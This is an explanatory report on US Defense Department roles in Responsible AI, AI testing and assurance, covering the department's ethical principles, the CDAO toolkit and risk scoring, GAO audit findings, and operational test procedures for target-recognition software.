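# Responsible AI, Testing and Assurance Jobs in the US Department of Defense

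## What these jobs are and where they sit

The US Department of Defense employs civilian and military staff to check that its artificial intelligence (AI) systems are lawful, tested and fit for use. The department, also called the Pentagon, has used the additional name Department of War since September 2025. It uses AI, or plans to, for tasks such as matching financial transactions and finding objects in surveillance video. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the department had recorded 378 current or planned uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, includes the figure.

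The staff do three kinds of work. Responsible AI staff turn the department's ethical principles for AI into guidance, training and risk assessments that project teams can use. Testers test systems first during development and later with ordinary military users operating them. Reviewers judge whether the evidence is good enough to send a system to military units, which the Pentagon calls fielding. One person can do more than one kind of work. For instance, the official description of an AI tester includes building the case for a system that commanders and buyers will rely on.

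### The principles behind the work

They all work from a short text, the five AI ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. The principles cover every AI system the department has, whether in combat or in the back office. The table gives each one in plain words. The department wrote them without any one system in mind, so the last column illustrates how they apply to one example, software that scans aerial video and marks vehicles as possible targets.

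| Principle | In plain words | One demand on a target-recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for how they build, field and use AI. | A commander who strikes a vehicle that the software marked by mistake cannot pass the blame to the software. |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias low. | Developers compare error rates across regions and vehicle types, in case a model that learned from desert footage takes farm trucks elsewhere for rocket launchers. |
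| Traceable | The people who work with a system understand it well enough, and others can audit its data, design and methods. | The team keeps a record of which images went into training, who labelled them and which version each unit runs. |
| Reliable | Each system has a stated use, and testing covers that use for the system's whole life. | Good results on daylight video of open country do not clear the software for night video of a city. |
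| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there is a way to shut it down. | The unit can switch the software off if it starts marking ambulances. |

The word "appropriate" in the first row sets no fixed amount of human control, so someone has to decide how much checking a marked vehicle needs before anyone acts on it. Someone also has to decide how much bias is too much and how much testing is enough. Much of the work in these jobs is answering such questions for one system at a time.

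The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department's leaders. The board spent 15 months on them. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with outside experts, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested its draft against policy scenarios in a tabletop exercise and against intelligence about possible military uses of AI in a classified session. The proposal, *AI Principles*, reached Secretary of Defense Mark Esper in October 2019.

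Esper adopted all five principles four months later, but the wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* differs from the board's. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The adopted text omits "outcomes". It also replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the principle on reliability. Where the board wrote of shutting down systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", the final version says only "unintended behavior". That change may matter little, since the shorter phrase presumably covers escalatory behaviour too, but dropping "outcomes" does seem to narrow the commitment.

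The board attached twelve recommendations to its proposal, and two of them describe work that people in these jobs now do. One was to improve the department's techniques for testing AI. The other was to sort AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature technology in low-risk uses could move quickly while immature or dangerous uses got more scrutiny.

On May 26, 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense sent orders to the rest of the department in a memo on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for putting the principles into practice in the design, testing and use of AI. The memo (Department of Defense, 2021) set out six "foundational tenets". The first is governance, with clear lines of oversight and accountability across the department and in each component (such as a military service, combatant command or defense agency). The second, "warfighter trust", covers user training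 and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback. The third is managing risk throughout an AI product's life, from purchase onwards. The fourth is including Responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems. The fifth is cooperation with universities, industry and allies, and the sixth is a workforce that knows how to do all this.

The memo also set up a Responsible AI Working Council. Its members, at the rank of colonel or the civilian equivalent, came from the services and from other offices, including the offices of the department's lawyers, inspector general and independent testers. The council had to write an implementation plan, which came out in 2022. It also had to identify the skills the department needed to build "a cadre" of Responsible AI experts, and present them by October 1, 2021.

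### Testing and assurance

Developmental testing is done while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. For the target-recognition software, a test team might run the model on video it has never processed before, count the vehicles it misses and the false alarms it raises, then blur or tilt the images to find out which conditions make it fail. The developers use the results to change the model, and the team tests it again.

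The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why AI is harder to test than most military equipment. Older kinds of AI follow rules that a programmer wrote, and testers can treat them as "just software". The difficulty starts with machine learning, in which a model works out its own procedure from a large number of examples. A computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), most of which have no straightforward meaning to a person. A small change in the input can change the answer. The model's behaviour also depends in complicated ways on its training data, and developers keep altering the system during testing. A good result on one batch of video is therefore only modest evidence of how the system will perform on the next.

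In its February 2025 guidebook, the department advises its test teams to get involved before the design has settled and to make sure that a practical test programme could check each requirement. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has some property. The guidebook left a large gap, even at the time, by deferring the particular problems of testing generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to later editions.

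Operational testing checks whether the system works for its mission when typical military users operate it in realistic conditions. Software that meets its specification can still fail at this stage. An analyst on a night shift, with a lagging video feed and other work to do, may start to ignore the software after too many false alarms, or may accept its marks without checking them. Neither failure would show up on a developer's test set. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, sets out the department's separate procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

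Assurance means producing and judging evidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The evidence includes test results, security checks, legal reviews and records of the training data, and someone has to put it all together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Five of its seven authors worked in the Pentagon's AI office, one at MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the government) and one at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

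Their method starts from the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its owners want, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. They do not think anyone can make such a system free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk the mission justifies. The team then builds an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. The system counts as assured once the people with a stake in it accept the argument and have enough confidence in the claim. The decision about risk is not permanent, and the confidence lasts only as long as somebody keeps checking, because models change when developers retrain them and real-world conditions drift away from the training data.

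Kapusta and colleagues argue that the department's existing reviews miss faults because each specialist looks at only one part of the system. In their hypothetical example, a security team checks an AI-enabled robot for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but neither asks whether an opponent could place a misleading pattern in front of the robot's camera and cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Their framework is a proposal, not department policy, but the example gives a fair idea of what a reviewer adds to a tester's work, which is to look for missing tests. A tester can truthfully report that a system passed every test, but the system may still be unfit for use if an important test was never run.

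### Who employs the staff

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads AI adoption and policy for the whole department and houses the Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that two other CDAO branches also work on Responsible AI. One writes AI policy and checks particular uses of AI against existing rules to find gaps in the rules and safety problems. The other plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools across the department.

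The CDAO writes the guidance, but the components carry it out with staff and money they have to find themselves, so there are Responsible AI jobs well outside the CDAO. The components appointed or hired their own Responsible AI leads as one of their first steps under the 2022 plan. The CDAO's chief used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but in August 2025 the department put the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

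That under secretary was already in charge of the office for developmental testing, which published the guidebook. Operational testing has a separate overseer, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office, or DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons testing independently. Its director is the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing, according to *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* by Alexander (2023), who was then the office's chief learning and AI officer. Each of the office's action officers follows and assesses particular weapon programmes.

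The military services' test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, usually run the trials. They need people who can plan an exercise, collect the data and write up what happened. Programme offices, which buy and manage particular systems, also need testing staff. Outside research centres and contractors supply more. For example, a MITRE team worked for the developmental testing office and drew on experts from the CDAO, the operational test office and the Army's test command (Pomales, 2023).

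### Two official work roles

The Department of Defense's *Cyber Workforce Framework* catalogues the department's technical work as 74 "work roles" in seven groups. Each work role has a three-digit code and consists of a set of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. The department assigns people to these roles by the work they do, whatever their job title, position or civil service occupation, so an AI tester may well be employed as a computer scientist or an operations research analyst. A search by role name will probably miss many of these jobs.

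Five of the roles concern AI. One is for people who build it, one for people who help others use it, one for leaders who plan its adoption, and two for people who check it.

An AI Test and Evaluation Specialist (code 672) tests AI systems to establish that they are secure, robust and trustworthy and that they stay so, and tells leaders about any concerns. Among the tasks in the Department of Defense's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* are these:

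- testing AI tools against adversarial attacks (inputs that an opponent has designed to fool the model) in realistic operational settings
- testing how users interact with the system
- building assurance cases for buyers, commanders and operators

An AI Risk and Ethics Specialist (code 733) teaches the people who develop AI and assesses its technical and social risks, from design or purchase through to use. The Department of Defense's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* includes the following:

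- measuring whether AI tools comply with the ethical principles
- assessing technical, societal, organizational and mission risks
- working out ways for users and developers to report concerns about how the department applies the principles

The ethics and testing roles overlap more than their names suggest. Both involve choosing measures for judging an AI system's risks, and both require knowledge of machine learning theory, so philosophical training alone is not enough for the ethics role. The tester must also know the ethical principles and be able to check a data set for bias.

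Neither role's long task list includes approving or stopping a system. Testers "make recommendations" and report deficiencies, and ethics specialists communicate the results of their assessments. None of the five AI roles' definitions includes the final judgment before fielding as a task, which suggests that it belongs to people whom the department thinks of first as commanders, officials or managers. The two checking roles have outlasted the reorganizations of 2025, at least on paper. Slides from an April 2026 event of AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and technology professionals, still list both.

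### How many people do this work

There is no reliable headcount. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the problem to unfinished administrative steps. The department had approved the five AI roles and given them codes, but it still had to enter the codes in its personnel systems to identify particular positions. It also had not decided what qualifications each role required. The CDAO had the authority to assign this work to other offices and set deadlines, but had done neither.

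Officials were waiting because the CDAO wanted the Pentagon's work to match guidance on AI jobs that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets job classifications for the whole federal government, was still writing. GAO was not persuaded, because it expected the personnel office to finish well before the Pentagon could complete its own steps. The personnel office had meanwhile decided not to create an AI occupation, reasoning that people in many occupations do AI work. In a small Pentagon survey from late 2021 and early 2022, about a quarter of the 93 civilians who said they did AI work were operations researchers, and the rest included computer scientists and meteorologists. The sample was not representative, but it shows why counting AI workers by job title would not work.

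GAO made three recommendations. The first two were that the CDAO assign responsibility for the unfinished steps and set a timeline for them. Both were still open when GAO last updated its public tracker in September 2025. The third, to align the department's personnel plan with its other strategies, was partly done. In August 2024, the department had promised to code the AI roles by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but it said it needed more money, and it had sent GAO nothing further.

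In an October 2026 report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier AI recommendations. The workforce recommendations were still open as of May 2026, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That was four months before the deadline for coding the roles, so the May status does not show whether the department met it.

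The CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That count is firm, but it excludes testers and the Responsible AI leads in the services and agencies. Those leads almost certainly outnumber the three people in the central office.

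## The Responsible AI Division and its toolkit

In February 2026, the three people working in the Responsible AI Division were responsible for coordinating a department-wide plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (the Pathway). Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed it in June 2022. It consists of 64 "lines of effort", separate pieces of work meant to build the AI ethical principles into every stage of a system's life. According to GAO, the Pathway groups them under the six tenets of the 2021 memo and assigns them to particular organizations.

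According to the user guide for the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the Division coordinates the 64 lines of effort, but Responsible AI leads and their teams in the services and other components are responsible for them. The components also largely set their own pace. A 2023 department strategy on data and AI told them to take account of how mature they judged themselves to be.

The people running a project know its mission better than a central office does and have a better idea of how many errors it can tolerate, so there is good reason to leave so much to the components. But the Division then depends on staff and budgets that aren't its own, and on some regular way of keeping scattered teams in touch.

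CDAO officials told GAO that the Division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and by "streamlining" policy and regulatory barriers. The Pathway also rests on the argument that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so good evidence gets AI into use sooner. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) made this argument to a military audience, presenting assurance as the value of Responsible AI and a way to keep the military's edge. Matthew Johnson was then the Division's acting chief and the Toolkit's chief architect.

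The argument works well for a good system with wary users, but less well for a system that does badly in its assessment. A poor result is a reason to slow adoption, and the Division's job includes both assessing systems rigorously and speeding up their adoption.

### What the Toolkit contains

The CDAO published the Responsible AI Toolkit, the Division's best-known product, on a public website in November 2023. Its two main parts are a long series of questions for a project team, arranged by project stage, and a list of more than 70 tools, mostly open-source software, that can help the team answer them. According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the office does not endorse the open-source tools, and staff still need the usual approvals before installing one. The CDAO drew on earlier work, including worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology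 into the military, and the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Each question is labelled with the roles of the people who should deal with it, so an AI Risk and Ethics Specialist and a tester can each filter the list to their own items. The CDAO adapted these labels from the department's catalogue of work roles. The labels also show who does the work, who is accountable for it, and who only supports it, advises on it or needs to hear about it, so the programme manager does not have to work out which expert can answer each question. In a very small team, one person may have to take on several roles.

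The questions make up the SHIELD assessment, whose name is an acronym for six steps:

1. **Set foundations.** The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply to its project, along with possible harms and benefits, and starts a list of issues to track.
2. **Hone operationalizations.** It decides how to measure whether it is meeting each principle and dealing with each issue.
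3. **Improve and innovate.** It changes the design to reduce the problems, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
4. **Evaluate status.** It measures the results against its benchmarks.
5. **Log for traceability.** It checks that the records are in order, shares what it learned, and notes where no good method exists yet.
6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** It watches the system in service for falling performance, and keeps an eye out for new technology that could improve it.

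Short notes called Statements of Concern connect the steps. Each describes a risk (or sometimes an opportunity) in a sentence or two and estimates its likelihood and impact. The team gives it a priority, proposes ways to deal with it and returns to it at later stages. This helps keep a concern raised at a design meeting from being forgotten before the system reaches a test range two years later.

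The questions in the CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, which covers the planning stage, illustrate the work. Teams must say how they will measure error rates and whether those rates hold in unusual cases. They must consider what could go wrong if someone uses the system for an unintended purpose or combines it with future technology. They also decide which automated decisions need a person's approval and how they will oversee vendors. One item covers the effects on users, including mental workload and "moral injuries", the lasting distress that can follow from taking part in something one believes to be wrong.

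Some questions are "gates", which the team should resolve before it moves to the next stage. The Toolkit mostly leaves the pass mark to the project. For example, a gate might require acceptable performance on unfamiliar data, but the project's experts would have to define "acceptable". In 2023 the CDAO planned to add suggested benchmarks for common uses and a tool for deciding who is accountable for each gate.

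### How teams score risks

Teams can use the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* to judge how serious a concern is. It groups risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The operational heading is broad, covering combat, internal processes, legal and ethical problems, and the ways people and machines influence each other.

The guide also recommends that teams deal with them in a set order: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and, last, the operation of the model itself. It recommends this order because work at the later levels cannot make up for neglect at the earlier ones. If people labelled the training images badly, securing the servers will not make the model's answers correct.

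The scoring has four steps:

1. The assessors write down what would count as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence for their project.
2. They place each risk in one of four probability bands: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (above 80%). A grid turns the probability and the consequence into a number.
3. They decide whether to accept the risk, transfer it, mitigate it or avoid it, and then score it again. The new number is the residual risk.
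4. They add up the residual scores under each of the six headings.

In the guide's example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. If the team makes the event very unlikely, the score falls to 4, although the consequences would be just as bad.

When one AI system depends on another, the team estimates the dependency as a percentage and adds that share of the first system's totals to the second's. With a 30% dependency, a social total of 7 in the first system adds 2.1 to the second's social total. If the two systems depend on each other, the team does the calculation in both directions, and the percentages can differ.

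The department has no standard limit for these scores. The decision maker has to set one, and the question of whether to field a system that exceeds it should go to a higher level. The guide gives one possible limit with three conditions: each risk scores below 6, each heading totals less than 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. A back-office system might meet the last condition, but software that helps select targets never could, so its decision maker would need a different rule.

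The method is useful for ranking concerns within one project, but it is a rough measure of danger. A 1% chance and a 15% chance of the same extreme outcome fall in the same band and get the same score. The totals also rise with the number of risks listed, so a careful team can end up with a worse total than a careless one. The CDAO warns that the guide's questions are not "go/no-go criteria", and the same caution applies to the scores.

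### From a principle to a recorded decision

The Toolkit's user guide gives a partial example in which an object-detection team wants to apply the governable principle, under which an AI system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The CDAO suggests tools for "competence estimation", which help to show whether the system is fit to handle a particular input. Some of these tools estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Others do out-of-distribution detection, flagging inputs that differ too much from the training data.

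Suppose a unit wants to use software that marks vehicles in aerial video over a city at night, but the software was trained mostly on daylight footage of desert. At the planning stage, the team reaches the question of how it will measure and handle different kinds of error. It writes this Statement of Concern: "In video unlike its training data, the software may confidently mark civilian vehicles as military."

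For evidence, the team runs the software on 100 night-time clips and finds confident false marks in 60 of them. That is "likely" on the guide's scale. The assessors have already rated a strike on civilians as extreme, so the risk scores 12. The engineers then add an out-of-distribution detector, which holds back the mark on an unfamiliar clip and sends the clip to a human analyst. On 100 fresh clips, the detector misses false marks in 12. That is "very unlikely", so the score drops to 4.

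Somebody now has to decide whether to field the software. An official who looked only at the score, which is below 6, would miss the false marks in 12 clips out of 100, a poor result if people were relying on the marks to choose targets. It might be sensible to approve the software for daylight use over open country, but refuse night use over cities until the engineers have retrained it and the testers have retested it.

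The team records the concern, both test results, the model version, the approved conditions and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk. It also records what would prompt another review of the concern, such as a model update. After fielding, staff can track how often the detector withholds a mark. A sudden rise would suggest that the unit has moved into conditions the software was not trained for.

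The exercise is useful mostly because it leaves a record. If the software later marks the wrong truck, an investigator can use it to find out who knew about the weakness, what tests they had seen and whether the unit was using the software outside its approved conditions.

### Whether teams have to use it

The CDAO's launch announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes a "voluntary process", and according to the user guide, the Toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. The risk guide is also voluntary. The gates are only recommendations, so a programme manager can skip one without breaking a rule.

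Teams have practical reasons to use the Toolkit. A project may have to pass a legal review or get security approval to run software on a military network, and the reviewers will want the kind of documents the Toolkit produces. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show plans for following the principles and the Pathway, and the CDAO offers the Toolkit as one way to do that. The records also help if a project comes under sudden scrutiny. A small unit that builds a tool for itself and expects nobody to review it has much less reason to use the Toolkit.

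The CDAO released the Toolkit as a "minimum viable product", a basic first version that it would keep improving. It promised templates for documenting data and models, standard contract language for buyers, and a guidebook on finding the weak points of human-machine teams by attacking them in tests. It also planned to work with NIST during 2024 to develop the risk guide into a fuller framework.

A generative AI version of the toolkit came out on December 11, 2024. It turned the department's earlier memo of "guidelines and guardrails" on the technology into assessments that project leaders could carry out. It kept the structure of the original toolkit, with some new or altered questions and 33 more tools, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

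It also added a prescreening guide, which may be the most useful part, to help users decide whether they need generative AI at all. For instance, a clerk who needs the exact wording of a regulation is better off with a search engine that finds the text than with a chatbot that may make up a paragraph. The generative AI toolkit came out two months before the department's developmental testing guidebook, which did not cover the technology. But the toolkit was no more binding than the original, and the CDAO describes it as a "technical resource" for a system in which components govern their own AI.

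### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is the best evidence of what became of the division and its toolkit. The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026, following a provision in a Senate committee's report on the annual defense bill. They interviewed officials, collected documents and, between June 12 and August 14, 2025, surveyed ten components. Five were military services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force), two were combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command), and three were agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency).

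Each component answered for a single AI use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out a task of several steps by itself. GAO warns that nobody can generalize from these ten cases to the department. The count of 378 uses in February 2026 was itself probably too low, CDAO officials told GAO. The components were also describing their own projects, which may have made some answers kinder than an outside inspection would have been. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) relays the main results from GAO's report:

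| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one step to apply it. |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or had begun to. |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance. |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, and three did not know. |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not. |
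| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none. |

The components had made more progress on committees than on the technical work. Nine had an oversight body or were creating one, but only six had identified operational risks for the system in question. That is not very surprising, since it is easier to set up a committee than to work out how a system will fail. Some of the weaker answers may be reasonable, because a project at an early stage may not have a monitoring plan yet and a simple office tool may carry few risks. But the survey does not show whether a component that said it had found no operational risks had looked for them.

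The four cases without matching requirements seem the most worrying. Contractors build to the requirements, and developmental testers check against them. If no requirement mentions behaviour on unfamiliar video, for example, the contractor has little reason to spend money on it, and the system can pass its tests without anyone having examined that behaviour. The 2021 memo made requirements one of its six tenets for this sort of reason, and by mid-2025 the department had been working on that tenet for four years.

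The Marine Corps was one of two components that described obstacles better guidance would not remove. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of GAO's findings, it responded that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Toolkit's questions are on a public website, but teams can't use its software on secret data until someone brings each tool onto a classified network and gets it approved there. Until then, they have to do without the tools or build their own. These teams probably include many of the ones whose systems most need checking.

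The Air Force response concerned commercial models, which companies had kept proprietary. The Air Force could not see enough of the data, algorithms or other characteristics. This makes the traceable principle hard to apply, because it calls for data sources and methods that people can audit. Testers can still show a closed model thousands of images and count its mistakes, but they cannot check whether the training data included night-time cities. Nor can they check whether it included some of the test images, which would make the results look better than they should. Solving this depends mainly on contracts that give the government access, so the standard contract language that the CDAO promised in 2023 is important.

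### The working council

The Pathway left the components to solve most problems themselves, and the Responsible AI Working Council was where they could discuss them with each other. GAO found that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO's survey therefore took place mostly or entirely while the components had no regular meeting at which to raise such difficulties.

Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own AI governance system and struggled to find out what other components were doing, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither problem was severe, but a decentralized programme wastes effort this way when several offices write the same policy from scratch.

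CDAO officials acknowledged the gap and attributed it to other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. The toolkit explains only part of the gap, because the CDAO published it in December 2024 and the council stayed idle for about eight more months, though staff may have kept working on the toolkit after publication. A simpler explanation is that the office had too few people to run the council alongside its other work.

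The council resumed its meetings in August 2025, the same month the CDAO moved under a new superior. It still had no charter, so its members' duties and meeting frequency were not set out in writing. GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again". A charter would not guarantee useful meetings, but it would make a missed one visible and give a service's Responsible AI lead something to cite when asking why the next meeting had not been called.

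### Unfilled posts and unfinished work

A 2023 memo on resources authorized ten positions for the Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Seven were empty in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while the office was restructuring after its move. They did not predict when the vacancies would end.

By April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, the CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. This count is a weak measure of progress because it doesn't measure the quality of the finished work and the lines of effort differ in size. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component, for example, is much easier than building a new test method. Some of the 29 may never be completed in their original form, since the January 2026 AI strategy gave Responsible AI a different emphasis.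 Even so, 45% is a large share to leave unfinished, and the seven vacancies are probably part of the reason.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the Division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. As of late October 2026, GAO listed both as open, with no date set for completing them, EconoTimes reported.

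A few people could write the charter in a few weeks if their superiors wanted one. The staffing recommendation is harder to reconcile with what the CDAO told the auditors. The department has agreed to address a shortage that its own officials did not expect to fix by hiring. It might find another way, such as borrowing staff from the components, but that would take people from the teams that already do most of the work.

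On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The new name does not change the Division's legal position, but the office has become less transparent. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons did not provide an updated organization chart, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were unfilled. Prospective applicants to the Division could not learn from the website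 who runs it or whether it has hired anyone since February.

GAO also suggested that Congress step in over its older recommendations, evidently because it did not want to rely on the department's agreement alone. Those recommendations include some on the AI workforce and some on collaboration. An earlier GAO review of the department's AI strategy and how its offices worked together had produced seven recommendations. GAO issued the original, non-public version in February 2022, four months before Hicks signed the Pathway.

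## How an AI-enabled system is tested for operational use

The Responsible AI Toolkit is voluntary, but DoD Manual 5000.101 sets binding procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, the same day as the broader rules on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). It was still in force without amendments in July 2026, according to the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. It may change soon, because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced a plan to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals.

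The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) until test procedures for them mature. This excludes chatbots and probably much of the agentic AI GAO found among its ten cases.

Suppose an Army programme office is buying software that scans drone video and marks military vehicles, so that an analyst can check each mark and pass on the correct ones. The manual clearly applies to this kind of image-recognition aid. The department's 2025 guidebook covers the system's developmental testing, but test teams don't have to follow it.

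### Planning the test

The programme manager, who runs the purchase, sets up a team that includes the testers. Under the department's manual, the team must have experts in AI and in the data behind it. They help choose the performance measures, work out what data and computing power the tests will need, and include these needs in the contract.

The team's main product is a test strategy that covers both the model by itself and the whole system, including its users. The strategy must contain a "model card", a short document that describes the model's purpose and weaknesses, and a "data card", which describes where the training data came from and how the developers processed it. The amount of testing depends on an assessment of the risks to the user and the mission.

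The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental part of the strategy for the largest programmes the office oversees. The operational test office keeps its own oversight list, reviews and approves the operational test documents for programmes on that list, and rules on any exceptions to the manual. A modest software purchase may not be on the list, in which case the Army makes more of the decisions itself.

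Choosing the measures is hard because a model's score can fall when the mix of vehicles changes, even if the model stays the same. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose the test video shows 100 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, and the software marks 90 of the military trucks and 10 of the civilian ones. Recall and precision are both 90%. If the drone then flies over a district with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, the same error rates produce marks on 9 military trucks and 100 civilian ones. Only about 8% of the marks are correct, and an analyst would soon stop trusting the software.

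The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a detector for chemical attacks. If the contractor's reward depends on catching every attack, the developers will train the detector to avoid misses above almost everything else, and it may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The guidebook therefore advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximize, and to warn the programme manager if that doesn't match what commanders need.

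The manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the test organizations help write the contract terms for that access. In 2025 the Air Force described to GAO its trouble with closed commercial models, which arises when a contract lacks such terms or a company will not accept them.

### Keeping some of the images secret

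Testers have to examine the data behind a model as well as the finished product. The manual separates four data sets:

| Data set | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the training settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Assessing the trained model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
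| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

The test organizations keep the independent set away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to its images, even unintentionally. The manual also bars any overlap with the other sets. It requires scenes that represent real operations, a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and some allowance for faulty inputs. The programme manager and the test organizations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

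A rule that no image may appear in both the training and test data is weak protection by itself. Two frames taken a second apart can show the same truck on the same road in the same light. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by memorizing the scene. A careful tester would separate the data by flight, place and date.

The guidebook distinguishes verification, which covers whether the data are correct and correctly labelled, from validation, which covers whether they suit the mission. An archive of desert footage with every truck labelled correctly could pass verification but fail validation for a mission in a city.

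In an Army exercise called Ivy Sting 2, the 4th Infantry Division tested AI-aided targeting with models trained to recognize "hulks", the old vehicles left on a firing range. The software identified them as tanks and generated orders to fire, according to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*. The exercise was a sensible test of the process from detection to fire order, but a high score against hulks would be poor evidence that the same models could find a moving tank under camouflage netting.

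### Searching for weak spots

Contractors and government testers both do developmental testing. With most weapons, they can test a limited number of conditions and estimate the results in between, because performance usually changes smoothly. They also know from physics where to expect problems, such as near the speed of sound.

For most machine learning, no theory predicts how a model will behave between the conditions tested. A model may recognize a truck at two sun angles and miss it at an angle in between. The guidebook warns that standard statistical test designs tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is and can miss its worst failures. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods.

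Testers can still measure average performance with a planned sample of conditions. DOT&E continues to advocate this kind of statistical design, which gets a lot of information from a small number of expensive trials. To find the worst case, testers look for failures and use each result to choose the next test. If the software only just recognizes a truck in light dust, they might add more dust, then change the camera angle, until the software no longer marks the truck.

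Engineers can address some weaknesses through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the model as it runs and switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the model seems unable to handle a situation. A basic version is a detector that sends unfamiliar clips to a human analyst. Runtime assurance makes the system safer, but testers then also have to check that the monitor detects problems, that the switch happens in time, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers also have to check whether that person is tired or busy with something else. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) lists runtime assurance among its techniques, along with adversarial testing and continuous testing.

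### How many trials are enough

Suppose the Army requires the software to find a military vehicle at least 90% of the time, and the testers want 90% confidence that it does. In each trial, the software either finds or misses one vehicle in one scene.

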